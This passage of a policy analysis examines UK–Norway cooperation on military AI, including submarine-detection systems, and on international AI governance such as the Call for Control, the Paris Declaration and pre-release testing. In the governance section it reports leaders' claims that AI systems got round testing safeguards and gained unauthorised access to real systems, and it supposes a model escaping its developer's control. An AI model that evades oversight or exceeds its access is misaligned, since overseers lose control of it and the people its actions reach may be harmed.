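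At the top of the scale, a public body would change what it does because of a shared test. For instance, a group of Norwegian councils might drop a system that AI Norway had tested with British methods, or NSM might change its advice after a warning from the NCSC. Lysne's report and AI Norway's larger budget would not count, because Norway could have had both without Britain. Norwegian use of Inspect would not count either, because it has been free to everybody since 2024.

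## Developing military AI together

Britain's Taskforce RAID and Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI are responsible for the defence work. Both are new, and there is little public information about them.

### Taskforce RAID and the Norwegian centre

Keir Starmer announced the Rapid AI Delivery (RAID) taskforce at London Tech Week in June 2026, in his last weeks as prime minister. According to *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*, the government's page on the unit, the taskforce has £100 million from the Defence Investment Plan and reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces. The page does not specify the period the funding covers or name the taskforce's head. Government Technology's *New Taskforce to get AI on the frontline* mentions only "military and technical experts".

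The taskforce starts with four problems: analysing intelligence, making sense of radio and radar signals, planning operations, and using autonomous systems. The defence secretary, the Chief of the Defence Staff and three other senior leaders wrote more bluntly about autonomous systems in a June letter to staff, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), which refers to "AI-enabled swarms".

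Coulter, writing for the start-up news site Sifted, found founders and investors sceptical because the Ministry of Defence buys slowly. The government has partly addressed this by exempting RAID from standard financial and procedural controls, according to GovConExec's *UK Launches Taskforce RAID to Speed Military AI Deployment*. But the "front door" through which companies can send RAID their ideas is explicitly not a procurement process, so a company with a good idea may still wait a long time for a contract.

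The Norwegian body is smaller. Nordic Defence Sector reports that the Norwegian Armed Forces have set up a centre for applied AI at Kjeller, close to the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), which had ten employees at the time of the announcement. This is very probably the body in the Oslo statement, though the name differs slightly. Nordic Defence Sector also reports that the armed forces will spend at least NOK 1 billion, roughly £75 million, on data and AI over their long-term plan, which their *Call for abstracts* dates to 2025–2036. If the billion covers all twelve years, it averages about £6 million a year.

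The two bodies want the same kind of work. The Norwegian centre leaves basic research to the universities and looks for practical tools for logistics and office work as well as combat. The chain of command is awkward because both bodies belong to the armed forces, while the two ministries that coordinate the AI statement are civilian and cannot give either of them orders.

### What development, testing and adoption require

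The ministers want the two bodies to look for opportunities in "joint development, testing and operational adoption".

Developing an AI system together usually means training it on data from both countries. The ministers listed energy, compute, technology and investment as the strengths to combine, but not data, which may be the hardest to share. A 1996 arrangement protects classified information that passes between the two countries, but the owner of a recording still has to agree to release it, and the engineers who use it need security clearance. Norway's Cyber Defence runs the new centre. Its head, Major General Halvor Johansen, said in *Dette lærer Cyberforsvaret av Ukraina* (2026), a sponsored article on Tu.no, that more highly classified information must stay under strong national control.

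Engineers can partly avoid this problem by moving the model instead of the data. Britain could train a model on its own recordings and send it to Kjeller, where Norwegian staff would train it further on theirs and send it back. Neither country would hand over its recordings, but the finished model might reveal which submarines Norway can recognise, so it would be secret too.

Testing requires common interfaces, which are agreed formats for the data systems exchange. If British software reports the direction of a sound relative to the ship's bow, but Norwegian software treats it as relative to north, the combined system would send an aircraft to the wrong part of the sea, even though each program works correctly on its own.

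Lawyers must review the system before operational adoption, when crews begin using it on real missions. Both countries have ratified the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires each of them to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. They can share the evidence, but each must reach its own conclusion. Software that sorts sounds is arguably not a weapon, but if its output helps a crew aim a torpedo, a careful lawyer would review the whole chain from the software to the torpedo. Retraining the software after the review can change how it behaves, so the two countries would need a rule for when to repeat the review.

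The UK and Norway also need to decide who is responsible for mistakes. For example, British-built software on a Norwegian frigate might label a research vessel's equipment as a hostile submarine. The commander would be responsible for acting on the label, and Norway for what its forces do. But if the error came from a fault in the training data, the commander could not have known about it. A written arrangement should therefore settle who may change the model, who must report faults, and who can withdraw the model from both fleets at once.

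### The Lunna House Agreement and the shared frigates

The two defence ministries had already included AI in the Lunna House Agreement of December 2025. One of its aims is continued support for exploring work on defence technology, "including AI and autonomy". The text, *Defence Agreement* (UK Ministry of Defence and Norwegian Ministry of Defence, 2025), is no more binding than the AI statement. Under the agreement, each side pays its own costs and can leave with 90 days' notice.

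The British and Norwegian defence ministers meet in an annual council, their vice chiefs of defence chair a military committee, and a separate dialogue covers equipment and industry. "Autonomy in the High North" is one of four areas for "deep and targeted cooperation", and the ministries can agree further arrangements, with their own financial terms, for particular projects. RAID and the Norwegian centre could work together under such an arrangement without waiting for an AI memorandum.

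The two countries could also develop AI for their combined fleet of Type 26 frigates, which specialise in hunting submarines. The fleet will have eight British ships and at least five Norwegian ones. The Norwegian ships will be "as identical as possible" to the British ones, with the same technical specifications, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Defence's *Norway and United Kingdom sign framework agreement* (2025). Engineers who fitted an AI tool to one ship could in principle fit it to all the others. But every ship would then share the tool's weaknesses, so an opponent who found one could exploit it against both navies.

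Singsit (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Norway selects UK-built AW101 helicopters for future Type 26 frigates*, that Norway had also picked a British-built helicopter for the ships. The Royal Navy's submarine-hunting Merlins belong to the same family.

Joint work on uncrewed systems is less advanced. Britain is joining a Norwegian programme for motherships that carry uncrewed mine-hunting and undersea vehicles, according to the British announcement of the pact, *UK and Norway to operate together to counter Russian undersea threat*. Shephard's *Kongsberg Maritime and Thales UK team on Arctic Hunter Type 92 proposal* describes a proposed uncrewed submarine hunter that a Norwegian and a British company say they could deliver by the end of the decade. The Royal Navy has not yet set a requirement or timeline for one.

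### How AI could help find a submarine

Narayan and Micaelsen did not name a first project. Undersea surveillance is the natural candidate, because both countries depend on seabed cables and pipelines, and the British government counted a 30% increase over two years in Russian vessels threatening its waters. Nordmo (2026) reported in *– Målet er å styrke Natos evne til antiubåt-krigføring* that in June Norway also took on more responsibility for NATO's anti-submarine work.

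A navy finds a submarine mostly by listening. Microphones on the seabed, towed behind a frigate or in buoys dropped by an aircraft pick up the faint, steady tones of pumps and propellers. A computer turns the sound into a picture of pitch over time, and an operator looks for lines that the sea's natural noise would not produce.

AI could enter at four points, with more at stake at each one.

| Task | What the AI does | What an error would cost |
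|---|---|---|
| Screening | Picks out the minutes of sound worth an operator's time | A submarine passes unheard, or operators drown in alarms |
| Classification | Suggests what made the sound | A trawler looks like a threat |
| Tracking | Joins reports from several sensors into one route | Ships search in the wrong place |
| Tasking | Sends an uncrewed vehicle to look | A gap opens where the vehicle was |

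Neither navy publishes a list of its recordings, but geography gives a fair idea of what each holds. Britain probably has the larger archive from the open North Atlantic, collected by frigates, patrol aircraft and submarines. Norway sits beside the route from Russia's northern bases and should have more from the Norwegian and Barents Seas. Its civilian scientists also know much about local whales, fishing traffic and water temperature, which bends sound and so changes what a microphone picks up. A model trained only on recordings from off Scotland could do badly near the ice edge. Both countries fly P-8 patrol aircraft, so their buoy recordings may be the easiest to combine.

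Testers would measure how often the system misses a submarine and how often it raises an alarm when none is there. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms.

Because submarines are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make almost every alarm false. In a hypothetical line of 200 seabed sensors, software that checks each sensor once a minute makes 288,000 checks a day. If one check in a thousand gives a false alarm, that is 288 false alarms a day. If one submarine crosses the line every ten days and the software catches 90% of them, only about one alarm in 3,200 is real, and any crew would stop paying attention to them.

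The usual remedy is to combine sensors. If the software raised an alarm only when two neighbouring sensors both reported a submarine, and their errors were independent, false alarms would fall to about two a week. But the chance of detecting a submarine would fall from 90% to 81%. The errors would not be fully independent, though, because one noisy trawler can set off both sensors.

Missed detections are harder to count, because a navy does not know about the submarines it never heard. The best way to estimate them is a trial in which a British or Norwegian submarine follows a secret route and testers later compare its log with the alarms. Britain has nuclear-powered submarines and Norway has diesel-electric ones, which sound different, so each could supply a target that the other lacks. A trial with few passes would give only a rough estimate. Eighteen detections in 20 passes would suggest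 a 90% success rate, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 68% and 99%. Even with more passes, a Russian crew trying to hide might avoid detection more often than a friendly one.

The two countries would not have to build the whole network themselves. *Britain leads biggest NATO undersea effort since Cold War* (Allison, 2026) describes a British-led programme to connect seabed sensors, uncrewed vehicles, ships and satellites. Norway is among the countries that sponsor it or may soon. Commodore David Burton, who directs the programme, said the alliance had "lots of things and no internet". He also wants a test environment, because published standards do not show whether two systems work together. RAID and the Norwegian centre could supply a difficult first test case.

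### What Ukraine offers that Norway cannot

Britain has a more ambitious partnership on military AI with Ukraine. In the declaration of 24 August, which the UK government published, Burnham and Volodymyr Zelenskyy promised to develop models jointly, share data and computing power securely, and check together that systems are safe and reliable. Companies are to work on agreed military problems, and universities on subjects such as autonomy and synthetic data. The leaders also promised to begin with pilots and bring forward further arrangements "within the next few months".

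The Oslo statement includes no pilot projects and gives no date. But the Ukrainian declaration isn't binding either, and The Next Web's *The UK and Ukraine have signed a declaration on AI-enabled military capabilities* found no budget or delivery milestones for it. The strongest evidence that the declaration has substance is A1, a new defence AI centre that Ukraine is developing with the British government. According to Militarnyi's *Ukraine and the United Kingdom Launch Center to Accelerate AI Adoption*, the centre's staff will analyse battlefield data and build autonomous systems.

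Battlefield data is valuable because it includes outcomes. A drone crew soon learns whether the vehicle in the picture was a tank or a decoy, and whether jamming cut the link. The enemy then changes tactics, and new data arrives within days. Norway is at peace and cannot supply such data, even from exercises, because the opposing side in an exercise follows safety rules and takes part for only a short time.

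Norway can offer test conditions that Ukraine lacks. FFI's *The European Defence Agency tested unmanned combat vehicles in Norway* reports that in February, teams from nine European countries spent ten days north of Oslo testing armed uncrewed vehicles in snow and with poor communications. Ukraine's experience is also of little help in finding a quiet submarine in deep Arctic water. Johansen said more generally that not everything that happens in Ukraine is relevant to Norway. Norway might still gain from the Ukrainian work, because Burnham and Zelenskyy allowed for sharing its results with trusted allies if both agree.

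### Would it make either country safer?

The Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, a research institute in Oslo, has argued that AI and automation do not by themselves improve security. Undersea surveillance supports this argument. A perfect warning system is of little use if the nearest frigate is a day away, and Russia can respond with quieter boats or with decoys that trigger false alarms. Faster warnings could even make a crisis worse if commanders trusted them too much.

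However, neither government is relying on AI alone. The frigate deal is worth £10 billion, a hundred times RAID's budget. The Norwegian government is adding about NOK 115 billion to its defence plan up to 2036, of which the AI centre's NOK 1 billion would be less than 1%. The institute's argument supports judging each project by what ships and crews can do with it, but it is a weak argument for having no projects at all. RAID uses a similar standard, measuring success by "operational advantage delivered, not technology demonstrated".

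Human control of force is the more serious concern. Five days before the Oslo signing, Ali (2026), in *KI i krig er allerede ille nok*, called for a broad public debate in Norway about AI in war and feared that future uses would be worse than today's. Speed makes human control harder. Johansen said that data sharing can cut the time from observation to decision from days to minutes and even seconds. A person who has three seconds to approve a target can hardly judge it. One operator also cannot separately judge the targets of a hundred vehicles in a swarm. Radio barely works underwater, so an operator might be unable to approve an armed vehicle's targets there at all.

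Since 2022, Britain's stated policy has been that weapons which select and attack targets need "context-appropriate" human involvement. This could mean that a person approves each attack, or that a person sets limits on area, time and target before launch. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on the ministry's efforts to manage risk and check complex AI systems. But in a June 2026 letter asking staff to "be bold", the ministry's leaders still listed a legal and ethical framework for AI among the things to develop. Norway's position is also general. The Norwegian Ministry of Defence's *Strategi for kunstig intelligens for forsvarssektoren* says the defence sector is to develop and use AI "responsibly".

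The governments' main reply is that AI can protect people. *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, the British launch announcement, promises uncrewed systems that reduce the risk to human life. That is a fair argument for sending a machine to look for mines, but a much weaker one for letting a machine choose whom to attack. The British and Norwegian policies leave the line between these uses to be decided later.

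They may also disagree about pace. RAID exists to move quickly, while the Norwegian government wants to adopt new technology fast but avoid immature systems. A joint project that only finds submarines, and leaves every decision to attack with a named commander, would avoid most of these problems, though in a crisis a false contact could still lead a commander to fire.

### Signs of delivery in defence

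The first good sign would be a named project with a budget, perhaps as a further arrangement under the Lunna House Agreement. A sea trial against a friendly submarine would come next. The two navies could announce the trial and the number of passes without publishing the detection rate. They already have the aircraft and submarines, so a trial in 2027 is realistic if they can share the recordings. Software to predict when frigate parts will fail would be an easier start because it would require less secrecy and raise no questions about the use of force.

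The strongest evidence would be both navies using the same AI tool every day, with a published rule on who may switch it off. The frigates and helicopters would not count, because Norway chose them for other reasons. The closer naval cooperation in the UK Ministry of Defence's *New Royal Navy-Led Northern Navies Initiative* (2026) would not count either, because northern European navies had agreed to it two days before Narayan and Micaelsen signed the statement.

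## Agreeing on international rules for AI

Narayan and Micaelsen also promised more dialogue on "complementary and interoperable" AI governance. Two countries' rules are complementary if they cover different risks without contradicting each other. They are interoperable if both countries accept the same test, technical standard or incident report, so that a company or regulator can reuse work done under one country's rules to satisfy the other's. The UK and Norway can meet both conditions while keeping different laws.

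Once the EU's AI Act applies in Norway, an American company that sells one frontier model in both Norway and Britain will have to write up the model's training and tests in the form the act prescribes. It might also write a second account for AISI in Britain. If each takes 400 hours of staff time, the company spends 800 hours. If officials agreed on a shared core that took 300 hours, plus 100 hours of separate material for each country, it would spend 500. Accepting each other's tests could save more time, since a good cyber test takes months to build. The drawback is that each country would also accept the other's mistakes. If AISI missed a fault and Norway relied on its result, nobody in Norway would check again.

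Officials can start on this without legislation. In 2024, the British and American institutes planned an "interoperable programme of work", which the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* describes as a shared approach to evaluating models, including the methods, infrastructure and processes.

### Norway follows the EU, and Britain has no AI law

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems such as recruitment software. It has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but no public body has to test a model before its release.

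An EU regulation applies in Norway only after Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and the EU add it to the European Economic Area agreement and Norway writes it into national law. The Norwegian government put a draft law out for consultation in June 2025 and hoped to have it in force by late summer 2026. According to the government's record of the conference with Japanese companies, its speaker said "we are adopting the EU AI Act on Europe's timeline", which suggests that the work was still unfinished. That timeline has been changing, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules. Norwegian companies that sell AI in the EU must follow the act there whether or not Norway has adopted it.

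This limits what Norway can offer Britain. Some high-risk systems must be checked by an approved laboratory, and the act allows laboratories outside the EEA to do this only if their country has an agreement with the EU. Micaelsen could not arrange that for British laboratories by himself. He has more freedom over voluntary testing and over how the two governments warn each other about incidents.

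Britain has no general AI law. Existing regulators apply their own rules to AI. The medicines regulator, for example, handles AI in medical devices. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but Burnham's ministers have argued against a bill. At Labour's conference this autumn, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). He argued that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because it lacks the power and data centres to build it and copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

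This is a weak argument. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, called it an overstatement, since a developer that copies protected work mainly risks being sued by the copyright owners. More importantly, the models that worry Narayan's critics come from American and Chinese companies. British copyright law on training has little effect on models that companies train abroad and then sell in Britain.

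Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, whose department (BIST) coordinates the work with Norway, gave a better reason on 6 December. He told the BBC that an AI law could leave Britain without access to frontier models and that no single country could pass one (Constantin 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He also said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

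The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the closest thing to a binding measure. It would bring data centres under cyber security rules and require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. It would regulate the services that attackers target, but not the design of AI models.

Both countries signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. It is the first AI treaty meant to be legally binding, but it binds only countries that ratify it. Those countries must make sure that AI used by public bodies respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must address the risks from private companies' AI. The convention exempts national security and doesn't require anyone to test a frontier model before release. Both countries have also adopted the OECD's AI principles, which are voluntary.

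### What the leaders asked for in September

Støre began calling other leaders about AI in September, after new public warnings from people inside the industry. On 16 September, Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) quoted his reasoning that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made.

Five days later, he and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched the Call for Control, a text of less than a page (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories wrote that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They added that leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace governments' ability to manage the risks, and they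 made three demands.

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
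3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The word "mandatory" in the first demand is ambiguous. The demand is addressed to companies, and the signatories did not say that a law should require the tests. On a loose reading, a company could meet it by making tests compulsory in its own rules. The third demand is also cautious, since the leaders only asked UN members to explore the idea of an institution.

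Verification would probably be the hardest part. It means checking that a developer has done what it promised, such as testing a model before using it inside the company. Inspectors would need access to the developer's computers and staff, and the most important developers are American and Chinese.

Twenty-two leaders signed the Call at its launch. They were Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and 21 leaders from 20 countries (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The national signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day. The Call therefore had wide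 support among countries that use frontier AI, but not from the United States and China, which have authority over most of the companies that build it.

### Why Britain stayed out

On 22 September, Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that the British government was under pressure to sign the call. The likeliest explanation for why it had not signed is in Burnham's speech to the UN that day. He said Britain was uniquely placed to be an honest broker because it was America's closest ally, had deep ties with the EU and worked with China, India and Brazil. Hours earlier, Donald Trump had told the same audience that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Burnham hoped to mediate, which gave him a reason to avoid an appeal that neither Washington nor Beijing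 had joined. He also had his own agreement to promote through the G20.

The objection to this reasoning is that signing would probably have done Britain little harm. The Call does not criticise any country, and Canada and Germany, which are also close American allies, signed it. But France and Japan, also American allies, did not sign either.

Britain appears not to have signed since. The UK government's account of Burnham's Liverpool meeting with Støre, six days after the launch, does not mention the Call. On 30 November Burnham announced his own programme in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which does not mention the Call either. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, based on four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents;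 independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks; and AI should be used for good and kept away from bad actors.

The second and third guardrails are close to what Støre and Stubb asked for, but unlike them, Burnham did not call for mandatory testing or a new institution. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Reynolds's comments a week later make Britain less likely to sign soon, although the loose reading of "mandatory" would still allow it to.

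### Did the Oslo statement narrow the gap?

Britain and Norway had already moved closer on 9 November, three days before the ministers met in Oslo, when Burnham and Støre signed a declaration in Paris with seven other heads of state and government and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the text, which lists the Call among the efforts it builds on. France and Japan also signed, so three of the six large absentees from the Call had now signed a text that builds on it.

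| Subject | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Declaration, 9 November | Oslo statement, 12 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | "Mandatory" | No explicit requirement; compliance with safety standards throughout a model's life | Two agencies share good practice on testing |
| Independent evaluators | Enough access to assess risks | Developers support them "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Not mentioned |
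| Serious incidents | Shared reporting | Common categories and timely sharing, with a possible new mechanism | Not mentioned |
| New international institution | UN members explore one | None proposed | None proposed |
| Norway | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Britain | Not among the signatories at launch | Signed | Signed |

The Paris signatories used weaker verbs than the Call did, but they described the work more specifically. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test methods and results. Developers promised to build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training. But these commitments have large qualifications. Developers will support outside evaluation "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could read as permission to change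 nothing. Google and Meta are not on the list of companies.

In Oslo, Narayan and Micaelsen mentioned neither the Call nor Paris and set out no binding measure. They agreed to look for ways "UK and Norwegian initiatives" could reinforce cooperation in international forums. The obvious candidates are the Call and Burnham's G20 plan, so the wording lets each government promote its own project without endorsing the other's. Norway had announced six days earlier that it would follow up the Call, so they probably left it out deliberately.

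The statement therefore avoids the disagreement. That was reasonable, since two digital ministers could hardly settle a question their prime ministers had left open. They did find some common ground on capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack their own experts. Støre and Stubb had asked for every region to have access to trusted evaluation, and Burnham has since said he is opening AISI's expertise to other countries. A joint British and Norwegian offer to train evaluators from, say, Kenya would suit both governments and need no new treaty.

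Britain has also shown that it can work closely with countries that signed the Call. Its joint statement with Germany covers research, testing and international standards for advanced AI, according to Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*.

### Who should make the rules?

The case for an international institution is that frontier models cross borders. A model that escapes its developer's control in California could attack a hospital in Bergen, and Norway has no right to inspect the developer beforehand. The signatories of the Call cited real recent incidents as evidence. AISI's letter to Burnham, published on 30 November, adds to the case. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is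 no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

The main problem is the time it takes to set up an international institution. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and its statute came into force in July 1957. At the same pace, an AI institution proposed in September 2026 would not exist until the spring of 2030. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the atomic agency at the start, but neither the United States nor China has signed even the Call.

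Burnham and the signatories of the Paris Declaration favour coordination among governments and companies that are willing to act now. This approach is faster and can build on the international network of AI institutes. It also has the cooperation of the companies, which AISI needs for its testing. But it cannot compel a company that does not join. Burnham also wants a wider agreement, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that he will need both the United States and China for guardrails against losing control of AI.

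Reynolds and Trump are both cautious about international rules, for different reasons. Trump objects to limits on American AI, and his White House is wary of measures that could let Chinese companies gain ground. Reynolds worries about losing access. Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials also fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if the UK creates a new regulator. Meta's decision to withhold a model from the EU in 2024, which it blamed on unpredictable regulation, is some evidence for this kind of worry. But the leading American companies still sell their models in the EU under the AI Act, so a law does not necessarily drive them away.

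Reynolds's argument is strongest against Britain acting alone. A company might give up British customers to avoid a British rule, but would find it much harder to give up Britain, the EU, Canada, Australia and Singapore together. His point that no single country could pass such a law is therefore a better reason to seek a common rule with the countries that signed the Call than to reject compulsory testing altogether, as he did.

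Other people in Britain want to go further. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, has called for pre-release testing to become the norm. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, said on the same programme as Reynolds that AI training should pause.

AISI's letter is also a warning about the limits of testing. If nobody can yet prove that a more powerful model is safe, a compulsory test could catch some dangerous models but couldn't certify the rest as safe. The two governments would do better to begin with incident reporting and access for evaluators, which are useful even when the science is incomplete. Both governments already support these measures in principle and don't have to wait for an institution to begin them.

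### Where they can act in 2027

Britain and Norway sit in different rooms, which is a practical reason to coordinate.

| Occasion | Norway's position | Britain's position | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 summit in Miami, mid-December 2026 | Not a member | Member | Britain could gather reactions to AISI's proposed standards and share them with Oslo |
| G20 under British presidency, 2027 | Could attend as a guest | Chair | Britain could invite Norway to the AI meetings |
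| Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation, 2027 | Chair | Outside | Norway could bring AISI in to brief its neighbours |
| UN dialogue on AI governance, New York, 2027 | Member | Member | Both could support shared incident reporting |
| G7 under American presidency, 2027 | Outside | Member | Britain could pass on what Washington will accept |
| European and international standards bodies, all year | Member through Standards Norway | Member through the British Standards Institution | They could propose a common format for test reports |

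AISI is due to publish details of its new international standards before the Miami summit. Norwegian officials will have little time to comment, but they could still ask that the standards fit the AI Act. If the standards do not fit, companies will have to write two sets of documents.

Norway's best opportunity is its year chairing the Nordic-Baltic group, because the Norwegian ministry plans to follow up the Call there, according to Nordic Defence Sector. Six of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries were on the launch list. Lithuania and Sweden were not, though Sweden had held an election eight days earlier, which may explain its absence. If Norway brought in both and agreed on one format for incident reports across the region, Britain could adopt the same format without signing the Call. The group's ministers have agreed on a joint statement on digital sovereignty, but this does not show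 that the group can change what its eight governments do.

The standards bodies may matter more than the summits, though they get less attention. Britain stayed in CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards organisations, after it left the EU, and Norway belongs to both. Experts in these organisations are writing the technical standards that will support the AI Act. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to have met the matching part of the act. If British and Norwegian experts wrote a testing method into one of these standards, it could affect companies across Europe. Writing standards is slow, however, and AISI's staff may well prefer to test models.

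### How to tell whether the dialogue leads anywhere

A joint proposal to a standards body or the UN would count as joint output. So would a published template that lets a developer describe a model once for both countries. Officials could write the template by the end of 2027, since companies already produce much of the information it would cover. An invitation for Norway to the G20's AI meetings would be an encouraging early sign but would count only as contact.

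The strongest evidence would be a change in how either government handles a real model. For example, Norwegian authorities might use an AISI test instead of commissioning their own, or AISI might receive a Norwegian incident report within a day and use it to warn British hospitals. Outsiders could check the first from published decisions, but the second might become public only months later.

If Norway got a requirement for independent evaluation into the Manchester Compact with British help, that would be better evidence that the dialogue had worked than the Compact itself or a British signature on the Call. The Compact would not count by itself, because Burnham was already planning a global agreement before the Oslo signing. Norway's AI law would not count either, since it follows from the EEA agreement, nor would the repository promised in Paris. A British signature on the Call would be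 a real change of policy, but the credit would probably belong to the two prime ministers or to events.
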